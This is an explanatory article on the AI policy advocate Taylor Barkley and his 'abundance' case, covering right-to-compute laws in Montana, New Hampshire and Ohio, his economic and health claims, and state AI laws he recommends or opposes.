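# Taylor Barkley's techno-optimist "abundance" case on AI policy

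## Barkley's career and the ideas behind his AI commentary, to 2024

Taylor Barkley is an American technology policy advocate at the Abundance Institute, a Utah nonprofit that promotes artificial intelligence, new energy sources and other emerging technologies. He argues that AI will raise living standards and that rules against hypothetical harms do more damage than they appear to. He also supports a "right to compute", a proposed legal right to own and use computing resources, which government could limit only for strong and specific reasons. His outlook predates ChatGPT and comes from a free-market school of technology policy that developed at a handful of American research and advocacy groups, several of which he has worked at.

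### Career

Barkley comes from southern California and double-majored in history and political science at Taylor University in Indiana. The earliest job listed in *Taylor Barkley*, a biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, is assistant director of outreach for technology policy at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. In February 2017 he moved to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against regulation, as government affairs manager. According to the institute's staff profile, *Taylor Barkley*, he built relationships with lawmakers and agency staff and ran briefings for them.

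He then directed technology and innovation work at Stand Together and Stand Together Trust, part of the industrialist Charles Koch's philanthropic network. He next directed technology and innovation at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University. The center's page *Taylor Barkley* lists his duties as managing the research agenda and strategy and representing the technology portfolio. He then joined the Abundance Institute as director of public policy, and by 2026 he was its director of federal government affairs. He has also been a senior fellow at the Beacon Center, a Tennessee policy think tank, according to the center's *Our People*.

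Most of these jobs are in outreach, management and government relations, which probably explains why Barkley has published much less than the scholars he has worked alongside. This is an inference from his job titles, and he has not given this explanation himself.

### The Abundance Institute

Chris Koopman, the lawyer who founded the institute and runs it, followed a career path much like Barkley's. His TEDAI conference biography, *Christopher Koopman*, lists him as director of the technology policy program at Mercatus and later as executive director of the Center for Growth and Opportunity. In *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, a University of Utah article about the institute's affiliation with the university, Koopman recalled wanting to fix the problems he had spent years studying. The Abundance Institute gives 2024 as its founding year. It had a team of 12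 when the university profiled it, and it chose AI and energy as its first subjects, partly because AI uses so much electricity.

In a submission to the federal government, the Abundance Institute (2025) described its mission as creating "the cultural and policy environment" that emerging technologies need to reach their full potential. The cultural part is unusual for a policy organization. On its website, the institute writes that "Fear is costing us our future" and lists among its aims shifting the popular narrative from pessimism to optimism. Another aim is to shape policy before a technology goes mainstream. This is consistent with wanting regulators to wait for evidence of harm, because waiting is itself a policy, and its supporters have good reason to secure it before a scandal or an accident makes restraint unpopular.

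Koopman's colleagues like to recall old scares, such as the claims in the University of Utah article that reading in bed would ruin the eyes, cycling would cause appendicitis and radio would soften the brain. One of the institute's fellows, Louis Anslow, comes from the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects such episodes. The episodes are good evidence that people can be confidently wrong about new things, but poor evidence of how often alarm is wrong, because collections of foolish pessimism leave out justified warnings. A fair count would have to include the early critics of leaded petrol, who were right.

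The institute's funding is hard to trace. Its fundraising page, *Abundance Institute*, describes it as a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, and charities of this kind can generally keep their donors' names private. Civic Intelligence, a site that compiles nonprofit tax filings, lists revenue of $7,096,663 and assets of $1,532,853 in the institute's 2024 filing but does not list donors.

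The closest evidence on the institute's funding comes from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that regards the whole abundance agenda as "neoliberalism repackaged". Shortly after the 2024 election, it reported in The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, that almost all of the institute's staff came from the Center for Growth and Opportunity. A joint donation from the Charles Koch Foundation and the Huntsman Foundation, the charity of a prominent Utah Republican family, had established that center. The careers of Koopman and Barkley fit the claim about staff. The group had a strong motive to find a direct Koch gift to the institute, but it did not report one. Koch ties are therefore well documented for the institute's staff and several of their former employers, while the source of the $7.1 million remains unknown.

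The institute also shares the word "abundance" with a loose cross-party movement that wants to remove procedural barriers to the supply of housing, energy, health care and other essentials. Reporting on a policy forum, Stanford University (2025) summarised the movement's view that governments at every level fail to meet the country's most basic needs, and that the remedy is to cut red tape, weaken special interests and clear chokepoints. Many of the movement's best-known advocates are Democrats, including Ezra Klein, who co-wrote the 2025 book *Abundance*. The institute belongs to the movement's free-market side. Its chief economist spoke at the Abundance 2024 conference, which Stand Together, Barkley's former employer, helped to sponsor.

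### Techno-optimism in weak and strong forms

In *Techno-optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the belief that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. He distinguishes strong techno-optimists, who expect technology to bring about a good future more or less unaided, from weak ones, who see it as one important contributor among several and think it may fail if people use it badly or build the wrong institutions around it.

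Danaher considered five objections to techno-optimism. Critics may dispute the optimist's values, since more output does not obviously make life better. They may argue that people are on a treadmill, getting used to each improvement and ending up no more satisfied. They may also argue that the gains are environmentally unsustainable, that the optimist's confidence is irrational, or that technology is insufficient without political change. Danaher concluded that strong forms of techno-optimism do not survive these objections, but that a modest form may if it rests on people's collective capacity to steer technology toward good ends. Optimism then depends on what people do, presumably including what they do through government.

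Free-market writers accused of irrationality tend to appeal to history. A post on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, used the science writer Matt Ridley's phrase "rational optimist" for people who base their hopes on facts and historical analysis and who see innovation, growth, pluralism and human betterment as reinforcing one another. The historical record does favour them on average, since few people would trade modern medicine for that of 1800. But it cannot establish whether a particular new technology is similar enough to earlier ones for the average to apply.

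Koopman's remarks fall between Danaher's categories. He told the University of Utah that the future is something people build, which is close to the modest, agency-based form. He also said that "we have no choice but to choose optimism", which is more an attitude than a conclusion from evidence.

### Who has to prove what

Turning optimism into policy requires deciding who bears the burden of proof. The main influence on that question is Adam Thierer, who spent many years at the Mercatus Center and later moved to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. The title of his book *Permissionless Innovation*, which Mercatus first published in 2014, became this school's slogan. It means that people may try new technology without prior approval, and that law deals with specific harms as they appear. Mercatus's research overview, *Technology and Innovation*, still presents that default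 as the alternative to a "precautionary approach" that has buried entrepreneurs in permits.

The precautionary principle is the opposite default. It lets government restrict an activity before anyone has proven harm, and those who want to proceed must show that the activity is safe. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment said only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, went further and put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. Free-market critics mostly target the Wingspread version, and a supporter of the Rio wording could accept much of their criticism.

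Suppose a small company builds a talking AI tutor that teaches six-year-olds to read. Under the precautionary default, the company must first run a two-year trial to show that the tutor does not damage children's attention or their ties to human teachers. Under the permissionless default, the company can start selling immediately. Laws on fraud, negligence and children's privacy apply from the first day, but a regulator or parent who thinks the tutor is harmful has to produce the evidence. The two defaults lead to different outcomes only when the evidence is inconclusive, which is most of the time for a new product. In that case, the tutor stays off the market under the precautionary default and on sale under the permissionless one.

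A simple calculation, also with invented numbers, shows how the choice depends on the harm the tutor could do. Suppose the tutor has a 90% chance of being good for children, in which case two years of use would be worth 100 units of benefit. If it is bad, two years of use do an amount of harm H before the company withdraws it. Launching at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × H, while waiting has a value of zero. Launching is therefore better as long as H is less than 900, or nine times the benefit. The potential harm from a reading app is well below that limit, and the same is probably true of most consumer software.

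But the sum holds only if somebody notices the harm and withdrawing the product ends it. If the children never recover, H has to cover the rest of their lives and may easily exceed 900. The sum also leaves out what people would learn from a trial. Parents who buy an AI tutor are not a random sample of parents, so two years of sales could leave everyone as uncertain as before.

Arguments about advanced AI depend mostly on the same assumption. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. People who think frontier models could pose an existential risk are describing a harm that nobody could correct afterwards. Trial and error cannot address such a harm unless its probability is negligible or the early warnings are reliable.

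In the spring of 2023, an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that developers build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. In the Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023), Thierer endorsed a Bloomberg editorial that called this a formula for stagnation because no one can ever be "fully confident" about a technology's effects. That is a sound objection to a demand for certainty, but the letter asked for confidence, and the word "fully" was the editorial's addition. Regulators of aircraft and medicines routinely reach an adequate degree of confidence without certainty.

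Elsewhere on the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer complained that AI regulation treats innovators as "guilty until proven innocent". The phrase captures the burden of proof well, but the presumption of innocence exists to protect people from punishment, and a delayed product launch, though costly, is not a punishment. US law has required drug makers to show safety before sale since 1938. The two sides disagree about whether AI models are more like drugs or more like ordinary software, and Thierer assumes an answer when he makes the courtroom comparison. Thierer (2024) also told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that AI could add trillions of dollars to global economic activity. If that is even roughly right, a general delay would sacrifice an enormous benefit, and only a correspondingly grave risk could justify it.

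The Center for Growth and Opportunity published similar reasoning before the institute was founded. *Pausing AI development would be a mistake. Congress shouldn't meddle*, an op-ed from May 2023, asked Congress to stop legislating on AI for at least a year, rather than asking developers to pause as the open letter had. It argued that too little was understood about AI to legislate yet. Senators were comparing AI to social media, although driverless cars, diagnostic tools and customer-service chatbots have little in common, and a rule could be out of date within a month. The op-ed also argued that licences and mandatory testing before release would protect established companies from competition and shut out open-source developers. After that year, it recommended that Congress look at particular uses, ask whether existing law already covered them and consider filling any gaps.

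The op-ed's strongest point is about licences, since a large company can absorb compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. Its argument that nobody understood AI well enough in 2023 to write rules for it is weaker, because the same ignorance would prevent anyone from saying that AI's harms would be small or reversible. The center's copy of the op-ed has no byline, and nothing else establishes that Barkley wrote it, so it cannot count as a statement of his views.

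### Barkley's own words before 2025

His biographies list articles in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, *Scientific American* and *USA Today*, but little of his own writing on technology or AI from before 2025 is easy to find. He co-wrote *Called to Freedom* (2017), which is about why a person can be both Christian and libertarian, according to its subtitle. While at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, he had an author page at the business magazine Entrepreneur (*Taylor Barkley*) and discussed AI as a podcast guest. The Center's notice for the episode, *InfluenceWatch Podcast #285*, compares the alarm about AI to the panic over the Y2K computer bug, a comparison that comes from the notice, not Barkley.

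According to his ITIF biography, Barkley hopes the future will be so much better than the present that people today would not believe it if they saw it. Because this is a hope rather than a forecast, it does not commit him to either the strong or the weak form of techno-optimism. It is reasonable to infer from where he had chosen to work that he already favoured the permissionless default by 2024.

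## 2025: the case for AI growth and a right to compute

Barkley set out his own views on AI regulation in *Protecting our right to compute*, an op-ed that Tribune News Service distributed in March 2025. He later attached it to *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), the Abundance Institute's letter to Ohio legislators. In the op-ed he contrasted the Trump administration, which wanted to "let people build", with state legislators, who had by one count proposed more than 600 AI bills in two months. He recommended countering that trend with a bill in Montana and a constitutional amendment in New Hampshire.

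Barkley's central rule is that government should limit freedom only when it "demonstrably causes harm to others, not based on hypothetical risks". He argued that existing laws deal with harmful acts, and that many AI bills duplicate them at unnecessary cost. He accepted that a right to compute might already be implicit in American law, but thought the wave of new bills made an explicit right necessary.

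Others had proposed a right to compute before Barkley. Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* traced the idea to earlier campaigns for access to cryptography and cryptocurrency. The Montana bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had passed a "right to mine" law for Bitcoin in 2023.

### How Montana's act works

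On April 16, 2025, Montana's governor signed SB 212, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). The act requires any government action that restricts the private ownership or use of computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and almost anything else that processes information. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) identifies this test as strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard that American courts apply. The government carries the burden of proof under strict scrutiny and usually has great difficulty meeting it.

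Suppose a Montana town bans large home servers because the fans keep neighbours awake, and an owner sues. The town would have to show that protecting the neighbours is an interest of the highest order, that the ban is necessary, and that no milder rule would work. It would probably lose on the last point, since a decibel limit would protect the neighbours and still allow quiet servers. Under the ordinary standard for economic regulation, a court would ask only whether the ban was rationally related to a legitimate aim, and the town would probably win.

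The act gives an open-ended list of four compelling interests: risk management for AI-run infrastructure, fraud, harm from deepfakes that someone knowingly distributes, and nuisances from data centres. The protection is narrower than the word "right" may suggest. It covers only lawful purposes, and the legislature decides what is lawful. Because the act is an ordinary statute, a later legislature can repeal it or make exceptions. Its main effect is therefore likely to be on state agencies, counties and towns.

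### The missing human fallback

Barkley's op-ed called a "human-in-the-loop" safeguard a key feature of the Montana bill. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as Zolnikov introduced it, required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Operators also had to keep a fallback plan, review it annually and test it.

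Zolnikov himself then requested an amendment in the Montana Legislature that deleted these duties. A Senate committee passed the amended bill on February 25, according to *SB 212* on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The op-ed appeared on March 18, so Barkley was praising a requirement that had been removed from the bill three weeks earlier.

The enacted law requires the operator to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The operator may write the policy after the AI starts running. The duty applies only where the AI is a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define, as MultiState pointed out.

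Barkley and Chinault partly repeated the error in *Right to compute explained*, a later article for the State Policy Network, a network of free-market think tanks. They wrote that leading right-to-compute laws pair the right with infrastructure rules, often including human oversight, and that Montana's law "does exactly this". Later in the article, they correctly described the Montana requirement as a risk management policy. The error weakens the op-ed's claim that Montana had balanced freedom against public safety, because the fallback was the op-ed's main example of a safeguard.

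The fallback is also hard to reconcile with Barkley's rule about demonstrated harm, because a shutdown switch for an AI-run power plant guards against an accident that may never have happened. His support for it suggests that he accepts some precautions where the stakes are high, and he and Chinault allow human override mechanisms for critical infrastructure.

How much regulation Barkley's rule permits depends on what "demonstrably" means. Few people object to drink-driving laws, even though a drunk driver who gets home safely has harmed nobody, because statistics show that drunk drivers are dangerous as a group. If that kind of evidence counts, the rule permits a good deal of preventive regulation, and Barkley's dispute with regulators is about the quality of their evidence. If only harm that has already occurred counts, the rule would forbid drink-driving laws. The first reading is more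 charitable and probably closer to what he intends, although it gives little guidance on catastrophes with no earlier cases to study.

### New Hampshire and Ohio

New Hampshire's proposal, CACR 6, was shorter and in one respect much stronger, because it would have put a right to "freely access, use, and employ computation resources" into the state constitution, where later legislatures could not have overridden it with an ordinary law. The amendment would have barred rates, restrictions or limitations that "unreasonably burden" the right. That test is looser than Montana's, although the amendment also declared that the right "shall not be infringed". It contained no definitions, list of government interests or rule for critical infrastructure.

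The House Judiciary Committee voted 17–0 against the amendment in November 2025. According to the New Hampshire House's *House Record* (2025), members feared that its undefined terms would cause extensive litigation, that it might protect predators or obstruct efforts to shield children from harmful material, and that mistakes in a constitution would be very hard to correct. The full House rejected the amendment by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6* (2025), so it never reached the November 2026 ballot that Barkley had mentioned.

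CACR 6's supporters returned with a proposed statute modeled on Montana's. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026) shows that the House passed the bill in March 2026, after a 15–0 committee vote, and that the Senate sent it to interim study in May. The House evidently objected to CACR 6's form and wording more than to the idea. NH Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counted 108 submissions on the bill, 96 of them opposed, though people who write to legislatures are not a representative sample of the public.

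In October 2025 testimony, Barkley asked for changes to the *Ohio Right to Compute Act* (HB 392), a bill he supported. The bill originally defined a compelling governmental interest as a top-priority aim that government could not pursue "without burdening the lawful use of computational resources". Barkley warned that regulators could use this wording to justify wide restrictions in the name of "safety or convenience". He recommended Montana's definition, which requires that the interest cannot be achieved "through less restrictive means".

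For example, an agency that wants to stop AI voice scams has to burden some use of computers, so its aim meets the Ohio definition. Under Montana's wording, it also matters whether a lighter burden would have worked. Barkley's drafting point is sound, but Ohio's bill separately requires every restriction to be "narrowly tailored", which largely overlaps with Montana's wording. He also suggested a section explaining how citizens and companies could dispute violations.

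Barkley got little of this. The Ohio committee's amended version of June 2026 added Montana's phrase "in protecting the public" but not the "less restrictive means" test, and it has no section on disputes. The committee also expanded the list of compelling interests to include rules on how public employees use AI. It replaced "preventing and remediating" data-centre nuisances with "remediating" them, a change closer to Barkley's general outlook. A town relying on that item would apparently have to wait until a nuisance existed before acting. The bill expressly leaves the state legislature free to restrict computing.

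The Ohio House's *House Bill 392* listed no vote by the full House as of August 2026, and the Ohio House had listed no further committee hearing by late November. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) put the legislature's deadline in December. Of the three measures Barkley backed in 2025, only Montana's had become law.

### Objections to the right

Adam Thierer, whose writing on permissionless innovation shaped this school, told Pluribus News that a right to compute "essentially reverses the burden of proof". Barkley and Chinault also want the burden on government. They give the example of a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server. They link this to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but concede that its computing thresholds were meant to cover only the largest developers. They worry about the precedent,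 and do not show that any state has tried to license home servers.

Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes states overriding local government, objects to the strength of the right. In Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), she argued that the right should end wherever government has "legitimate" reasons to regulate, such as protecting children or shielding older people from scams. Montana's act names fraud and harm to minors as compelling interests, so it would not block every such law. But a legitimate reason is much easier to show than a compelling one. The main disagreement is about how often courts should overrule elected officials whose concerns are reasonable but unproven.

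Critics also argue that right-to-compute laws chiefly help large corporations rather than individuals, by limiting what states and towns can do about AI projects such as data centres, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. The article described Montana's law as nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for states. Montana's exception for data-centre nuisances answers part of the critics' objection, but a company with a large data centre and a legal department is still better placed to bring a strict-scrutiny case than a family with a home server.

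Eric Gastfriend, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the idea "deeply out of touch" because polls show strong public support for AI rules. Public opinion is a weak argument against a constitutional right, which exists partly to limit what majorities can do, but a stronger one against a statute, whose supporters need to keep winning votes.

### The TV price curve

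In November 2025, Barkley made the economic side of his case to Montana legislators. In his slides, *AI* (Barkley, 2025), he gave the primary mission of technology policy as "Put everything on the TV price curve". The slogan refers to a comparison of American consumer prices that the economist Mark Perry popularised in a chart. Between 2000 and 2022, the official price index for televisions fell by more than 95%, while the indexes for hospital services and college tuition more than doubled.

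The usual free-market explanation is regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (2023) that prices fall where technology can operate freely and rise where government controls the market. Barkley probably agrees, judging by his treatment of the curve as a policy goal.

The main rival explanation is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. Suppose a factory worker makes one television a day, a teacher teaches one class a day, and both earn $100 a day, so each television and each class costs $100 in labour. Years later, better machinery lets the factory worker make ten televisions a day, and wages across the economy have risen to $400 a day. The school has to match that wage or lose its teachers. A television now costs $40 in labour and a class costs $400, although no regulation has changed and the teacher is no worse at teaching.

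In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019), Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok tested the competing explanations for the long rise in health and education prices and concluded that the Baumol effect accounts for most of it. The Mercatus Center, Barkley's former employer, published the book and had no obvious motive to understate the role of regulation.

Quality adjustment exaggerates the gap further. When a new television has a better screen and sells at the old price, government statisticians record a price cut, so the television price index has fallen much further than shop prices. They adjust far less for improvements in medicine. David Cutler and colleagues found in *Are Medical Prices Declining?* (1998) that the real cost of heart attack treatment fell by about 1% a year between 1983 and 1994, once they counted the value of longer survival.

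The Baumol effect suggests that letting technology do some of the expensive labour would contain rising costs. Regulation still matters because professional licensing or a ban on AI therapy can prevent this. This is the best version of Barkley's slogan. It supports reviewing rules that reserve work for humans, but it does not show that deregulation would make hospital stays fall in price as televisions have.

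AI is getting cheaper much faster than televisions did. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test, for example, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and had fallen to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That 750-fold fall is unusually large, since the average rate would give about 47-fold over 18 months. Nearly all of the decline in cost happened when no right to compute existed outside Montana. Patients and students will benefit only if cheap AI replaces costly labour and providers pass on the savings.

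### The $97 billion estimate

Barkley's main economic figure was "at least" $97 billion of consumer surplus from AI in the United States in 2024. Consumer surplus is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it, and most of it never appears in GDP. He took the figure from *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal article by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson.

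Collis and Brynjolfsson asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, or $1,176 a year, which comes to roughly $97 billion across about 82 million users. The method suits free products because they have no price to indicate their value. In earlier work on Facebook, the two economists and Felix Eggers made some of the offers real, so participants had to leave the site to collect the money.

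The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay for it, and a few heavy users can raise the average. The user count came from late 2024, when more people used AI than in January. If the number of users averaged 60 million over the year, the same method gives about $71 billion. The total also leaves out effects on other people. For example, it includes the consumer surplus of a student who uses AI to cheat but doesn't subtract the harm to classmates.

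Even so, a surplus of tens of billions of dollars is plausible, and AI use has grown a great deal since. But the total surplus is a poor measure of what any particular rule would cost, because hardly any proposed rule would take AI away from everyone. A legislator needs to know how much of the surplus a given bill would remove.

### Two health claims

The slides also reported that people with depression had a 51% drop in symptoms after using Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. The figure comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), by Michael Heinz and colleagues. They randomly assigned 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use the chatbot for four weeks, and another 104 to a waiting list. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2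 points on the waiting list.

People without the chatbot therefore improved more than half as much as those who had it, so the 51% figure overstates Therabot's own effect. The difference of 3.7 points is still large for a mental health treatment. But a waiting list is an easy comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing. The researchers also monitored the conversations for safety. The trial is good evidence for a specialised, supervised chatbot but provides little evidence about an ordinary one.

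Barkley also claimed that a Microsoft tool diagnosed complex diseases four times more accurately than doctors, at 20% lower cost. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exercises in which the diagnostician asks questions and orders tests one at a time. Their system got about 80% right at an estimated $2,396 a case, while 21 practising doctors, working on a subset of the cases, got about 20% right at $2,963.

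Barkley reported those numbers correctly, but the test conditions favoured the AI system. The doctors were generalists who could not consult colleagues, textbooks or search engines, all of which a doctor would use in a difficult case. The costs were estimates from price lists. The test included no healthy patients, so it could not show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. AI models have improved greatly since then, and a newer one would probably score higher, but only a trial with real patients could show whether they do better when it is used.

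### Barkley's five principles

Barkley drew five recommendations for state policy from this evidence and listed laws to copy and to avoid. A law should solve an actual problem and be limited in scope. States should protect open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for others to use and modify, and should let the market lead. They should also oversee the government's own use of AI and support AI education and digital literacy.

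The first principle restates the op-ed's rule more practically, and it is easier to accept because a problem can be actual before it has injured anyone. Letting the market lead is the most contestable principle, because markets deal poorly with harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Consumer surplus shows only that buyers gain from AI. Oversight of government's use of AI is an exception to Barkley's preference for fewer rules, though it fits his distrust of state power. A citizen can stop using a bad commercial chatbot but cannot easily opt out of an agency that uses AI to decide on benefits.

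## Late 2025 to 2026: the hidden costs of precautionary regulation

Barkley objects to most AI rules partly on economic grounds. He argues that legislators overlook a rule's opportunity cost, which is the benefit of the products and research that would have existed without it. He has only sketched this argument, in his November 2025 talk to Montana legislators and in comments for *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, a 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Joshua Levine, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gave a fuller version in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute.

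The argument concerns rules that delay a product or persuade a company not to build it. In the short run, according to Levine, society pays to administer such a rule and loses some output. In the long run it loses inventions that never appear, and nobody can identify the people who would have gained from them. A patient doesn't know that a delayed diagnostic tool would have caught their tumour, so they don't write to a legislator, while parents whose child came to harm after using a chatbot may testify at a hearing. Legislators therefore see the harms a rule avoids but not the benefits lost because of it.

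This bias is real, but it can also hide the harm that AI does. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program rarely finds out why. And some of the losers from regulation are easy to identify, because they are companies. More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025, according to an opinion article in Gulf Today. The least represented losers are probably start-ups that nobody has founded yet.

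Will Rinehart connected the argument to the economics of uncertainty in *The Lurking Dangers in State-Level AI Regulation* (2024). Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had shown in 1974 that keeping options open has value when a decision is irreversible, which favours precaution. Rinehart replied that delay also sacrifices value, because an innovation is worth more now than later. He credited this point to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, although their 1994 book is best known for explaining why investors facing uncertainty are often right to wait. Together, these ideas support waiting only when what people would learn is worth more than what they would forgo in the meantime.

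### What a six-month delay would cost

Barkley estimates that AI tools were worth $97 billion to Americans in 2024. At that rate, if a rule kept Americans from using the tools for six months, they would lose about $48 billion in value. Barkley does not make this calculation. It is an illustration that assumes the rule blocks all use of the tools and has no benefits.

A more realistic rule might delay tools that provide 5% of the benefit, which reduces the loss to about $2.4 billion. If developers use the six months to fix a fault that would have cost users $1 billion, the net loss is $1.4 billion. If people then trust the tools more, and their extra use adds 1% to the total benefit, they gain almost $1 billion a year and the rule pays for itself in about a year and a half. All these numbers are invented, and changing them can easily turn a net gain into a net loss. For example, the rule never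 pays for itself without the gain in trust.

The simple sum can also be too low. If the benefits of AI are growing and a rule delays all of that growth by six months, the eventual loss is half a year of benefits at the later, higher level. If benefits would have levelled off at $300 billion a year, the delay costs $150 billion in total. Legislators should worry most about this kind of delay, but only a rule that slows the underlying technology would cause it, and a rule about one use of AI in one state is unlikely to do that.

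### Barkley's two lists of laws

In his slides for the Montana talk, Barkley listed laws that he thought the state should not copy: New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools; Colorado's AI Act of 2024; California's SB 53 and New York's then-pending RAISE Act, both on frontier models; and the Nevada and Illinois bans on AI therapy. He also listed bills in Michigan and California and "hundreds more".

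His list of laws to copy included Montana's right-to-compute law, Utah's 2024 AI act (SB 149) and Utah's law on therapy chatbots (HB 452). It also included model bills against discriminatory AI taxes, AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate deepfakes, and a bill to clarify that anti-discrimination law is technology-neutral. He added the federal SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules.

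The slides do not explain each choice individually. Most of the laws on the first list impose duties before anyone has shown harm, or forbid a use altogether. Most of those on the second punish specific misconduct, clarify how existing law applies to AI, or remove a burden. This division is an inference that fits Barkley's rule about demonstrated harm, but it fits HB 452 much less well.

### New York's hiring law

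New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that screens job candidates or employees up for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Suppose the tool advances 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer may publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool.

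*Null Compliance* (2024) reported that in the law's first months, about 155 student investigators posing as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only where the tool's output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a human's conclusion. Two employers can use the same software and only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Some of the 391 may have used no such tool, and others may have sent their notices by email.

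Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results had good reason not to publish them, since they could help a plaintiff in a discrimination case. The study therefore can't show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of them never reached the responsible department.

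The law was still in force in August 2026, according to employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). Enforcement may be getting stricter. The department has a new commissioner and a larger budget, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies in November to inventory their hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

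All this supports Barkley's judgment that other states should not copy Local Law 144. But it is poor evidence of a large hidden cost, because few employers visibly follow the law, so making them pay for audits can't have held back much technology. The cost might instead fall on employers who gave up useful software or reduced its influence to escape the law, though nobody has counted them. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a new set of AI bills in the city. Tomkowitz (2026) supported its case in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* by citing small businesses' worries about a patchwork of laws, which don't measure the cost.

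### Utah's therapy chatbot law

HB 452, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), took a different approach to a sensitive use of AI, therapy chatbots. A chatbot must disclose that it is not human before a user starts, after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. Its supplier may not sell users' health information or messages, or use those messages to target advertisements for other products. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

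The law also offers suppliers a defence if the state accuses them of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its licensing rules. To qualify, a supplier must file a written safety policy, involve licensed therapists in development and follow the policy in practice. It must also test the chatbot before release to ensure it poses no greater risk than a human therapist. Suppliers can sell a chatbot without meeting these conditions, but they then have less legal protection if something goes wrong.

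HB 452, which Barkley wants other states to copy, includes the precautionary idea of safety testing before release. Its ban on selling data also applies to suppliers who have harmed nobody. So the demonstrated-harm rule can't be what separates HB 452 from Local Law 144, and breadth can't be either, since both laws cover a single use of AI. The most likely difference is that New York forbids employers to use an unaudited tool, while Utah rewards suppliers who test theirs. That distinction is reasonable, but less absolute than Barkley's op-ed suggests.

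Utah also examined the problem before it legislated. Its AI policy office had made mental health chatbots an early priority, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. Utah has been willing to legislate on AI. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* counted 14 AI bills enacted there since 2021.

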